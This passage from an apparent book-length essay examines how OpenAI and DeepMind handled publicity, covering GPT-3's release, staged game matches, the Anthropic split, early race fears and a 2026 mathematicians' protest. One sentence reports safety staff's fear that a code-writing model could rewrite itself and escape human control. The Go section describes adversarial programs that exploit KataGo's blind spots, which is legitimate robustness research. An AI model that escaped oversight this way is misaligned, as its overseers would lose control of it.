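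Rivals could learn more from the evidence on scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) had reported how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, depends on its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The loss followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by the same percentage. Some trends held over a ten-million-fold range. The network's design made little difference by comparison.

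Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training data. According to the formulas in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best model size is proportional to compute to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of data is proportional to compute to the power of 0.27. A lab with ten times as much compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much data.

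Brown and colleagues tested the trend by training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The trend continued almost unchanged over another hundredfold increase in compute. Other researchers had recently argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", because doubling a model's size had improved the LAMBADA record by only 1.5%. Brown and colleagues replied that GPT-3's score on the same test showed this path was still promising. The results were very useful evidence for a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a bigger model.

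### A deliberately dull paper

OpenAI did little to publicize any of this. It published no blog post about the paper, which the authors announced on Twitter. "Cameron", the senior member of OpenAI who had spoken to Shevlane about GPT-2, said that OpenAI had delayed the paper because of concerns about AGI and then released "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper did not prominently feature samples of GPT-3's writing, which would have impressed most readers far more. Cameron admitted that a delay of a few months "doesn't really count", and he recalled the strain of waiting while another lab might publish first.

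His account fits what OpenAI visibly did, but a dull paper deters journalists, not researchers at rival labs, who read such papers all the time. This one also contained the kind of scientific detail that Bostrom had worried about most. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants at an October 2020 workshop expected models much larger than GPT-3 to keep improving.

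Connor Leahy, who had nearly published his own copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that OpenAI's work on GPT-3 was "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". He said that most researchers had considered scaling "very silly" before GPT-3, and that their skepticism had usefully slowed progress. He still helped build an open copy of GPT-3, because he thought safety researchers needed to study it.

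In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Facebook wanted to do the same, but their executives mostly held back until after ChatGPT. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 had already circulated a memo there in favor of scaling, so the idea did not spread only through the paper.

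### The API

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI announced an API that gave outsiders controlled access to GPT-3. They could send it text and get text back without receiving the model itself. The API began as a free two-month trial for selected users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI would be selling a technology it had once withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI had also changed its mind about products. When it announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it had written that building a product "would mean changing our focus", as TechTalks noted.

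In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Small firms could use a model too expensive for them to run themselves. OpenAI could also cut off people who misused GPT-3, which it could not do if they had their own copies. OpenAI promised to review every application before launch, asking how risky it was and who would use it.

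The argument that an API would limit misuse had some merit. Others had copied GPT-2 within months, but nobody had published a model as large as GPT-3 by February 2022, when the largest model from Leahy's group was about a ninth of its size. The API therefore gave OpenAI nearly two years of control over access to a model of that size. But as Shevlane observes, a company also needs to control access to charge for it, so concern about misuse and a desire for revenue both favored an API. The argument that an API would help small firms was weaker, since cloud companies could have rented a published model to them.

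Cameron's account of the API's origins suggests that money mattered, though not from the start. Researchers built the API around January 2020 so that more of their colleagues could try GPT-3, because they learned more about the model when more people used it. They soon realized it might be good enough to sell. Cameron said OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that showing it could do so would help its relationship with Microsoft.

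### Demonstrations by users

GPT-3 became famous in July, almost two months after the paper, when OpenAI began letting in more users and they posted what they had made. The developer Arram Sabeti wrote, "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future," and MIT Technology Review quoted him in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Shevlane found that tweets about GPT-3 rose from almost none on July 12 to about 900 every three hours around July 20. The most popular ones he found showed it writing working computer code. Synced (2020) mentions others in which it wrote recipes, advertisements and a comedy sketch.

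OpenAI had picked GPT-2's published samples by hand. With GPT-3, users chose which outputs to share, and people rarely post their failures. OpenAI still decided who got access. According to Synced, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, asked repeatedly and was not given it.

Altman then tweeted that "the hype is way too much". He may have meant it, since GPT-3 made plenty of silly mistakes. But he risked little by saying so, and a company about to charge for a product has good reason to keep customers from expecting too much. The publicity had also already had its effect by then. OpenAI's researchers had wanted to avoid attention, while the people responsible for the API needed it, so OpenAI had no single attitude to publicity.

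### The license to Microsoft

On September 22, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. News reports called the license exclusive, a word that does not appear in OpenAI's post. Other customers could keep using GPT-3 through the API, so the exclusivity presumably applied to the model itself.

Musk tweeted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The first complaint is awkward coming from him, because he had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not always share its science. The second is stronger. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money from the investors entitled to vote on major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, and so had an effective veto. Nadella took the criticism seriously, telling colleagues that October to think about Musk's perspective.

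Altman meanwhile wanted more money. In February 2021 he told Microsoft's executives that he hoped "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" so that they would be enthusiastic about investing again. They agreed the next month to invest up to $2 billion and kept this secret until January 2023, so OpenAI clearly did not need publicity for the deal itself.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

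Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 project, left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and several others to found Anthropic. Both the GPT-3 paper and the scaling paper had lead authors among the founders. Many outsiders assumed the founders had objected to selling GPT-3, although they did not say so publicly at the time. People have since given conflicting accounts of the departures.

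Hao writes that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language model as fast as possible, to lengthen its lead, but not to release it immediately. According to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, safety staff worried about the API because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and they feared such a program might one day rewrite itself and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway and largely overruled their later requests for tighter limits. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the book, Hao adds that Amodei thought Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal and considered such behavior dangerous in someone building AGI.

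Amodei similarly told Big Technology (2025) that training the models had not given him control over many other decisions. According to the profile, GPT-3 used 50 to 60% of OpenAI's compute, but others decided when to release models and how OpenAI presented itself. In a June 2026 interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

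A *Wall Street Journal* account, based on interviews with people at both companies and republished by To Vima, gives more weight to power and credit. Amodei and his sister, who co-led the language project, fought to keep Brockman off it. Amodei also felt he got too little recognition. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he promised him the same public relations treatment as Brockman and Sutskever, so OpenAI's leaders also competed for publicity for themselves.

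The same article describes an argument in early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. Brockman thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei replied that on sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was developing, it would be better to tell the government first. If the story is accurate, the two men disagreed about how to inform the public about AI long before OpenAI had a product. Brockman may also have given the exchange more significance after Amodei became a rival.

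OpenAI disputes that it was reckless. A spokesperson told Big Technology that its decisions on releases, partnerships and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". Both companies have a commercial interest in how people remember the split, and Anthropic's staff reportedly call their own brand strategy the "healthy alternative". Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI may be better evidence. They run to more than 200 pages, and the *New Yorker* used them for an investigation in 2026, according to Tech Brew. But they are one side's notes, and he was at odds with Altman for much of that time.

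In none of these accounts did Amodei's group ask for a smaller GPT-3 or a slower start on it. Amodei praised the model's "emergent quality" to the *New York Times* when it came out. He did not oppose selling products either. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he argued that an AI company should ideally be 75% devoted to the public good and 25% to the market. The dispute seems to have been about whom to trust with such a model and how soon to release it. The split also created another strong competitor, which tends to make a race more dangerous in Armstrong's model.

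### Codex, DALL-E 2 and the revenue target

Unlike its world-class Dota program, OpenAI's next showcases soon became products. In 2021 it introduced Codex, a model that writes computer code. GitHub, a Microsoft company, used it in Copilot, an assistant for programmers. According to the book *Supremacy*, Copilot was a turning point for Nadella because he could see a finished service. He and Kevin Scott began urging Microsoft's product teams to use OpenAI's models wherever they could.

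OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with sample images and a waiting list, and began charging heavier users that July. People could judge its pictures at a glance and share them easily, so each user could advertise the product.

By then OpenAI was under pressure to sell. Mira Murati, its vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that, according to Nadella and Scott, OpenAI had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in a deposition that Altman had given her this reason for the target. GeekWire reports that OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

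Her notes from the time and her sworn testimony are strong evidence of what Altman told his staff, but weaker evidence of what Microsoft demanded, since she was repeating his version of it. The revenue target was only 1% of the possible investment, so Microsoft probably cared about the sales mainly as a demonstration that customers would pay.

### Why OpenAI still wanted attention

OpenAI didn't write a blog post about GPT-3 in May 2020, but it wrote one in June, when it had an API to sell. This comes close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI could already have used the model in May to attract recruits, impress scientists or alarm officials. The timing suggests that the wish for customers made the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may have been saving its announcement for the API, and different people made the two decisions.

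OpenAI had to publicize GPT-3 to reach the thousands of developers who might build something with it. A need for investment alone would not explain the publicity, because a lab can show its work to an investor in private. Hao reports that OpenAI did so in April 2019, when a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 persuaded Bill Gates to stop opposing Microsoft's first investment.

Publicity probably still helped OpenAI recruit, though the company gave recruiting less prominence. OpenAI had ended its posts about GPT-2 and the Dota matches by inviting readers to apply for jobs, but it ended the main text of the API post by inviting them to try the product. It also wrote that the API would make it easier to build beneficial products. This claim may well have been sincere, but it was also a sales pitch, so it is weaker evidence of a public-spirited motive than DeepMind's free database of proteins.

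Of the possible motives for publicity, the wish to warn the public explains the least, since a company has little reason to frighten its own customers. By 2022, OpenAI could have missed its revenue target by keeping a strong new model quiet. It could also have lost an investment of up to $10 billion, if Altman had described Microsoft's position correctly.

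## Were the game milestones staged under favourable conditions?

From 2020 on, OpenAI's customers could discover its models' weaknesses themselves, whereas the labs had helped set the conditions for the earlier game matches. If a lab chooses rules under which its program can hardly lose, its researchers learn little from a win, but most of the audience will be just as impressed. Favorable rules would therefore be evidence that the labs held the matches for publicity rather than for science.

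A lab may also have innocent reasons for simplifying the rules. Teaching a program every part of a complicated game may take months, and the team may first want to know whether its methods work at all. Simplified rules are more suspicious if the lab hides them or keeps them when it could have dropped them.

Critics complained that the conditions were unfair, that the labs and the press claimed too much, and that winning a game was the wrong thing to measure. They often mixed these complaints together. We can't infer much about the labs' motives from the third, because scientists can sincerely choose a poor test.

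### Dota 2, one against one

In August 2017 OpenAI announced that its bot had beaten top professionals at one-on-one Dota 2 "under standard tournament rules" and had learned the game "from scratch". Some tournaments do include one-on-one games, but these are a small part of Dota, and the bot could play only one hero. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2017) pointed out how much these limits narrowed the problem. He was impressed by the win but less sure that it was an advance in machine learning.

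The bot also received data directly from the game instead of looking at a screen. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* noted that the bot knew the exact distance between characters, which people judge by eye, and that programmers had built in some techniques. Brockman replied that the win still mattered because the bot had learned mainly by playing against itself.

The claim that the bot learned "from scratch" was an exaggeration. Five days after the match, OpenAI explained that its staff had approved a few dozen lists of equipment, picked the one the bot would use, and trained one of its opening maneuvers separately. Before the games against Arteezy, they found that the newest version lost a lot of health in the first skirmish, so they used an older version for that part and finished combining the versions 20 minutes before he arrived. OpenAI called this "small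 amounts of 'coaching'".

The tricks that visitors found at the tournament are a better reason to doubt the bot's ability. Valve offered a prize to anyone who could beat it, and htxt.co.za reports that players had won all 50 prizes by the end of the night. One trick was to buy two cheap items that made a player faster than the bot from the start. The bot was weak against tactics that had never come up in self-play. OpenAI published the tricks itself, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only headlines.

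### Dota 2, five against five

OpenAI changed the rules of the five-a-side game several times over the following two years. The table combines OpenAI's announcements with the list of games in the paper by Berner and colleagues, which includes private matches.

| Date | Opponents | Heroes | Couriers per team | OpenAI Five's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Staff and audience teams | The same five for both sides | Five | Won 4–0 |
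| August 5, 2018 | Strong players, mostly former professionals | Pool of 18 | Five | Won 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret (private) | Pool of 18 | Five | Lost 1–2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Two top teams | Lineups chosen by a third party | One | Lost 0–2 |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | Three professional teams (private) | Mixed | One | Won 10–0 |
| April 2019 | OG | Pool of 17 | One | Won 2–0 |

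The couriers caused the most argument. A courier carries items from the shop to a player's hero. Each team normally shared one, which the enemy could kill, but OpenAI gave every hero its own invulnerable courier. According to OpenAI, the couriers kept bringing healing items, so its heroes could keep attacking instead of retreating. Many viewers felt they were not watching real Dota. After the August 5 match, Matthew Gault of Vice argued that the program had won only because of "significant guardrails and an inhuman advantage", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*.

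OpenAI denied that switching to one courier later that month caused its losses at The International. Its record in private games partly supports this, since the program had already lost to Team Secret with five couriers and later won 12 games in a row with one. But it had trained for much longer by the time of those wins, so the extra couriers may well have helped it earlier in August.

The small pool of heroes probably gave the program a larger advantage. Before a game, the teams take turns choosing heroes, and a good lineup can nearly decide the result. OpenAI had its program estimate the chance of winning for each of the roughly 11 million pairs of lineups possible with 18 heroes. All 117 heroes would allow more than 22 quadrillion pairs. The human players had spent years learning to choose from the full list, and much of that knowledge was useless here. In the first game on August 5,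 the lineups looked about even to the human observers, but the program estimated its chance of winning at 95%. In the third game, the audience chose the program's heroes, and the program estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost.

Berner and colleagues replied by training versions of the program on larger pools of heroes. Early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They admitted that the gap might grow later in training, and they measured progress in games with only a handful of heroes. The experiment makes it plausible that the program could have learned the full game, but OpenAI never demonstrated this in a public match.

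OpenAI dealt with reaction time more convincingly. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that in June 2018 Brockman calculated the program's average reaction time as 82.5 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds to respond to something they see. OpenAI slowed the program's reactions to 200 milliseconds before the August match and saw no change in how it played. The version that beat OG averaged 217 milliseconds.

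That version still received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, several times a second. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to click on a hero to check its equipment. Berner and colleagues acknowledged the difference but did not think it biased the comparison much, and said that making the program read the screen would have made training many times more expensive. This is a good reason not to use images, but OpenAI could have limited the data to one part of the map at a time, as DeepMind did with StarCraft.

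Some people also questioned the choice of opponent, because OG had played poorly since winning the world championship. Irpan (2019) found that the team ranked about 11th in the world when it lost to OpenAI Five. He thought this hardly mattered, because once a program reaches semi-professional level, it mostly needs more training to beat the best. The ten private wins against other professional teams support his view.

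The private games also suggest that OpenAI did not always wait until it expected to win before playing in public. By April 2019 it had good reason to expect a win. But in August 2018 it had just lost to Team Secret, and Berner and colleagues write that they thought the program was probably not yet as good as the best players. OpenAI still took it to The International and made the rules harder beforehand, so it did not arrange that event to guarantee a win. It could still have wanted publicity, since few people would be impressed by a victory in a game that players did not recognize as Dota.

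### StarCraft II

When DeepMind presented AlphaStar in January 2019, it said the program took about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either of its professional opponents, and needed 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions rather than by clicking faster.

Players who watched the recordings disagreed. In several games AlphaStar controlled groups of soldiers in different places at once, pulling each injured soldier out of the fight just in time. Its average speed was low because it did little between battles. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, explained that DeepMind had capped the program at 50 actions in any five seconds, or 600 a minute. AlphaStar could use all 50 in two seconds, a rate of 1,500 a minute. Professionals can also reach very high rates, but many of their clicks are repeats that do nothing.

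AlphaStar had another advantage in the first ten games, all of which it won. It could see everything visible to its units and buildings across the whole map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera around. DeepMind then trained a new version that also had to move a camera, and the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat it in a live game. One game is weak evidence, and the new version had trained for only a week, but the loss made it reasonable to suspect that the wider view had helped AlphaStar a good deal.

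AlphaStar also played on a single map and only as Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races. One of its two opponents, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, normally played a different race. DeepMind was open about these limits, and it deserves some credit for arranging the fairer game itself and broadcasting the result.

The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2019 met most of the objections. It viewed the map through a camera, played all three races and could take at most 22 separate actions in five seconds, less than half the earlier cap. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. This did not show that it was better than the best professionals, which many people had concluded from the ten wins in January.

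### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind's first account of AlphaZero, in December 2017, reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, thought the score meant little. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of effort into programming it to spend longer on some moves than others. The match used a year-old version of Stockfish with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which was far too little for the 64 processor threads it was using.

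AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on hardware that is hard to compare. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialized AI chips, which do neural-network arithmetic very fast but would be of little use to Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so one can argue that either had the advantage.

DeepMind ran a much better test for its full paper in *Science* a year later. Each side had three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move, and each program managed its own time. Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, the same as in a computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

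AlphaZero's share of the points therefore fell from 64% to about 57%, and its lead on the rating scale that chess players use fell from about 100 points to about 52. Longer games between strong programs produce more draws, which explains some of the change, but Romstad was probably right that the first match had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead. AlphaZero was still the stronger program. Volunteers recreated it from DeepMind's description as Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in a major computer championship in 2019, in a match that DeepMind did not help organize.

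### OpenAI's robot hand

In October 2019 OpenAI published a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. In 2017 Brockman had hoped that a less ambitious "robot hand" would help change OpenAI's prospects. The program controlling the hand learned to turn and hold the cube by reinforcement learning in a simulation. OpenAI varied the simulated cube's size, weight and friction so that the program would also work with a real one.

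An ordinary piece of software, Kociemba's algorithm, chose the moves to solve the Rubik's Cube, and the neural network carried them out. Gary Marcus, the critic whom OpenAI later did not let try GPT-3, complained that the title of OpenAI's paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, would make people think a neural network had learned to solve the cube. He thought the title should have been about manipulating it.

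OpenAI had mentioned Kociemba's algorithm in its announcement, and using it made sense because computers had been able to solve a Rubik's Cube for decades, while controlling a five-fingered hand was an unsolved problem. But far more people see a title than read an explanation further down the page.

The success rates were also lower than the video suggested. OpenAI tried each condition ten times:

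| How the program tracked the cube's faces | Scramble needing 15 turns | Hardest scramble, needing 26 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI gave the first row in its announcement and both rows in the paper. With only ten attempts, these rates are rough. Even so, a video of a complete solution shows what the hand could do when an attempt went well. Such a video is fair evidence that the task is possible, but it doesn't show how reliably the hand can do it, which matters more to anyone who wants to use a robot.

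### Claims that went beyond the result

The labs' technical papers usually made careful claims. Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve "any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that a lab could simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Few jobs fit this description, because most do not have two opposing teams and nobody can simulate them accurately.

The same people claimed more in public. On stage in 2017, Brockman called the Dota bot a step toward systems that can learn messy real-world tasks, "Like being a surgeon", according to Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*. He also said the bot was still limited. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was the first to defeat the world's best players in competitive esports. Crosbie, in *What OpenAI Victory in Dota 2 Means for the Future of eSports*, had to explain that the bot could not replace a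 member of a professional team. Fortune (2017) went further than OpenAI's announcement and listed delivery routing, strategic planning and traffic management as applications.

A bot that can practice for thousands of simulated years is not much of a step toward surgery, where trainees cannot learn through that much trial and error on patients. This gap between the papers and the public remarks is better evidence of a wish for publicity than the match rules are, because the restrictions mostly saved the researchers work, while the comparison with surgeons did not help the research.

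### Did the games measure the right thing?

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this complaint most systematically in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which appeared a month after the robot hand. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. He argued that any comparison of two systems' intelligence has to account for what their designers built in and how much practice each has had, because a developer with enough data can "buy" almost any level of skill.

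OpenAI Five is a clear example. OpenAI estimated that the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota before it beat OG, whose players were roughly in their twenties. The program was more skillful at the restricted game, but by Chollet's definition the players were far more intelligent, since they had become nearly as good with a tiny fraction of the practice. They could also have learned a new hero in a few days. OpenAI's experiment with 80 heroes does not undermine this comparison, because it shows only that the program could have learned more heroes with more training.

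Marcus had made a related argument about AlphaZero in 2018. DeepMind said the system had mastered its games without human knowledge, but Marcus pointed out that its designers had given it the rules and a search method suited to board games. He thought its success showed the value of building in the right structure, not that learning alone was enough.

Both criticisms limit what one can infer from the matches, but the matches still had value. OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to improve their learning methods, and a difficult game is a good test of those. A win is a much worse measure of progress toward AGI, which has to handle tasks that nobody has trained it for. The labs' leaders cared about AGI and often described the matches as steps toward it, so Chollet's objection applies more to how they described the wins than to the experiments.

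### Beating superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, which was played under its usual rules, a champion could not test for every weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaZero's. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that made it stronger than any human.

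The adversarial programs beat KataGo without playing well. One gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the stones until it is too late to save them, although a decent amateur would see the danger in time. People can learn the trick and use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games this way.

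KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, which helped against the original attack but not against new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues reported a new attack that beat the updated program in 91% of games. They also trained a version by repeatedly attacking it and letting it adapt, but still found an attack that won 81% of the time. A different kind of neural network was also vulnerable.

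AlphaGo may have had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that their attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders couldn't test the attack on it. Lee Sedol was unlikely to find such a flaw in five games, because he was trying to play good moves. Beating him showed that AlphaGo was stronger than a champion in normal play, which is what DeepMind had set out to test. It did not show that AlphaGo would always play sensibly, which people also need to know before trusting an AI system with anything important.

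OpenAI came closer to testing for weaknesses when it let the public play against OpenAI Five. It did so because a single match could not prove "a broad understanding of the variety of challenges" that human players can present, as Berner and colleagues wrote. The program rarely lost, but players had only four days to look for weaknesses, and nobody trained a program to attack it.

### What the labs can say in their defense

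OpenAI and DeepMind disclosed most of the conditions that critics complained about, sometimes in advance. The critics got many of their facts from the labs' own posts and papers. In June 2018, OpenAI said its program still played with restrictions, and that even its August goal of beating professionals assumed a limited set of heroes. It also published the rules for the August 5 match beforehand.

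The labs also removed several of the favourable conditions and tested their programs again. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish, though by a smaller margin, and OpenAI Five won with a single courier. AlphaStar remained extremely strong under tighter limits, although DeepMind could no longer show that it was better than top professionals. If the original wins had depended entirely on the conditions, these later results would have been much worse.

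The research was also useful outside games. OpenAI trained the robot hand on the same computing system as the Dota program. It later used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, to train language models, including the first version of ChatGPT, on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI had published that algorithm in July 2017, before the Dendi match, so its later usefulness is a good argument for the research but not for staging public matches.

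On this evidence, the labs did not rig the matches. They started with easier versions of hard problems, as engineers usually do, and announced results before they had finished the harder versions. This suggests that the desire for publicity affected when they announced results, and sometimes how they described a win, more than what they were trying to find out.

### The mathematicians' declaration

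By September 2026, people could no longer object that AI was good only at games. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how liquids and gases flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and asks whether AI might "solve" mathematics as people say it has solved chess and Go.

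Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration that one of them posted on his blog (Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but complained that companies were using these problems as a benchmark and that this harmed mathematics.

The medallists argued that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because people could hardly solve one without finding new ideas, which others then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. If an AI company produces the answer and moves on, much of that work may never happen. The medallists also complained that companies often announced solutions in a rush, before anyone had isolated the new ideas or properly credited earlier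 work.

In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett (2026) describes AI companies as racing to solve the best-known problems to show what their models can do. Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. He now wrote that companies were increasingly focused on a race to develop very powerful AI, regardless of its value to society.

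The harm the medallists describe has no close equivalent in the game matches. Lee Sedol agreed to play AlphaGo, and people could keep playing Go afterwards. But a mathematical problem can be solved for the first time only once, and a student who might have learned a great deal from working on it loses that chance.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that if machines can solve celebrated problems, that is itself a discovery about how hard the problems were. In the other reply, Levent Doğan of LMU in Munich agreed that understanding matters most but pointed out that universities rewarded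 mathematicians for producing results long before AI companies did. He also thought it naive to expect corporations to share mathematicians' goals. Nguyen has an obvious interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong. He did not respond to the complaint about rushed announcements, the one a company could most easily fix.

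## How the labs weighed racing when they decided

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had worried about a race, or about losing one, for more than a decade before mathematicians outside the companies objected to the AI race in 2026. This worry could have made the founders either more hesitant or more eager to publicize their systems. They may also have thought about racing and publicity separately.

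### Hassabis's hope for a single project

Hassabis wanted to avoid a race by having only one team. According to Mallaby, whom the LessWrong essay *Book Review* quotes, he planned for elite scientists to gather at a secluded research center and build safe superintelligence. Hassabis took the idea partly from the Manhattan Project and from Ender Wiggin, a science-fiction hero who trains on a secret space station. In Armstrong's model, a team without rivals can take every precaution because nobody can overtake it.

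In 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. OpenAI launched that December with support from both men. Mallaby writes that they "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis, and that OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall" for people who believed in a single project. This account probably reflects Hassabis's anger. Musk may have had the idea without the meeting, because he and Altman were already exchanging plans for a new lab in May and June 2015.

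The meeting also shows a risk in Bostrom's suggestion that a lab might share information only with chosen audiences. DeepMind had privately described its plans to people it thought were allies, and they later backed a competitor.

Publicity could have drawn in more teams, which would have worked against Hassabis's hope for a single project, but it could also have persuaded the best researchers to join DeepMind. There seems to be no public record of which effect he expected, or of anyone at DeepMind asking whether the AlphaGo match might encourage a race. This is only weak evidence that nobody asked, because DeepMind's internal email has stayed private.

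Hassabis may have thought that publicizing AlphaGo would do little further harm. DeepMind announced it in January 2016, nearly seven weeks after OpenAI's launch, when his hope for a single team had already become much less realistic. He also told reporters in Seoul that human-level AI was many decades away. If he believed that, he had little reason to fear that a Go match would leave less time for safety in the last stage of development. But he said it at a press conference, where it was convenient to sound reassuring.

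### OpenAI's fear of DeepMind

While Hassabis worried about having several teams, OpenAI's founders worried that a single team, his, would win. The emails quoted here are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* unless another source is named. In March 2016 Brockman suggested telling *Wired* that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". The next month, Musk wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

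Someone who holds this view has less reason to worry that a showcase will help rivals catch up. But in Armstrong's model, evenly matched teams are especially dangerous. The two views concern different disasters. A balance of power may help if AI works as intended and someone misuses it, but not if teams in a close contest cut corners and build AI that nobody can control.

Musk's email of February 19, 2016, sent about three weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, is the best early evidence that fear of a rival made OpenAI want a visible success. He thought the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". In the next paragraph he asked for a result that would impress potential recruits. Recruiting was part of racing for Musk, because he wanted the recruits so that OpenAI could keep up with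 DeepMind.

Others at OpenAI said they shared his fear. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we," Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk in September 2017. They were refusing to give him control of OpenAI at the time, so they had a reason to stress common ground. A blunter, undated note among the trial exhibits reads, "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first". "Brain" is probably Google Brain, and the writer took race dynamics as a reason to hurry. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* attributes the note to Altman, but nobody has confirmed that he wrote it.

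In December 2018, Musk emailed OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars a year and that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but Tech Emails, a collection of court documents, includes it. According to PC Gamer, Musk linked to a *New York Times* article about AlphaZero, one of DeepMind's showcases, and added that DeepMind was "doing a lot more than this". Publicity about one lab's success accompanied a demand that another lab spend far more, as the case for silence predicts. But Musk had made a similar demand eleven months earlier after seeing a chart of conference papers, so AlphaZero probably confirmed his fear more than it caused it.

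### The exchange of January 31, 2018

The chart came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to work on self-driving cars at Tesla. It showed that Google had submitted 83 papers to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had each submitted 20 to 30. Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders 42 minutes later. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would become irrelevant. He saw only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both.

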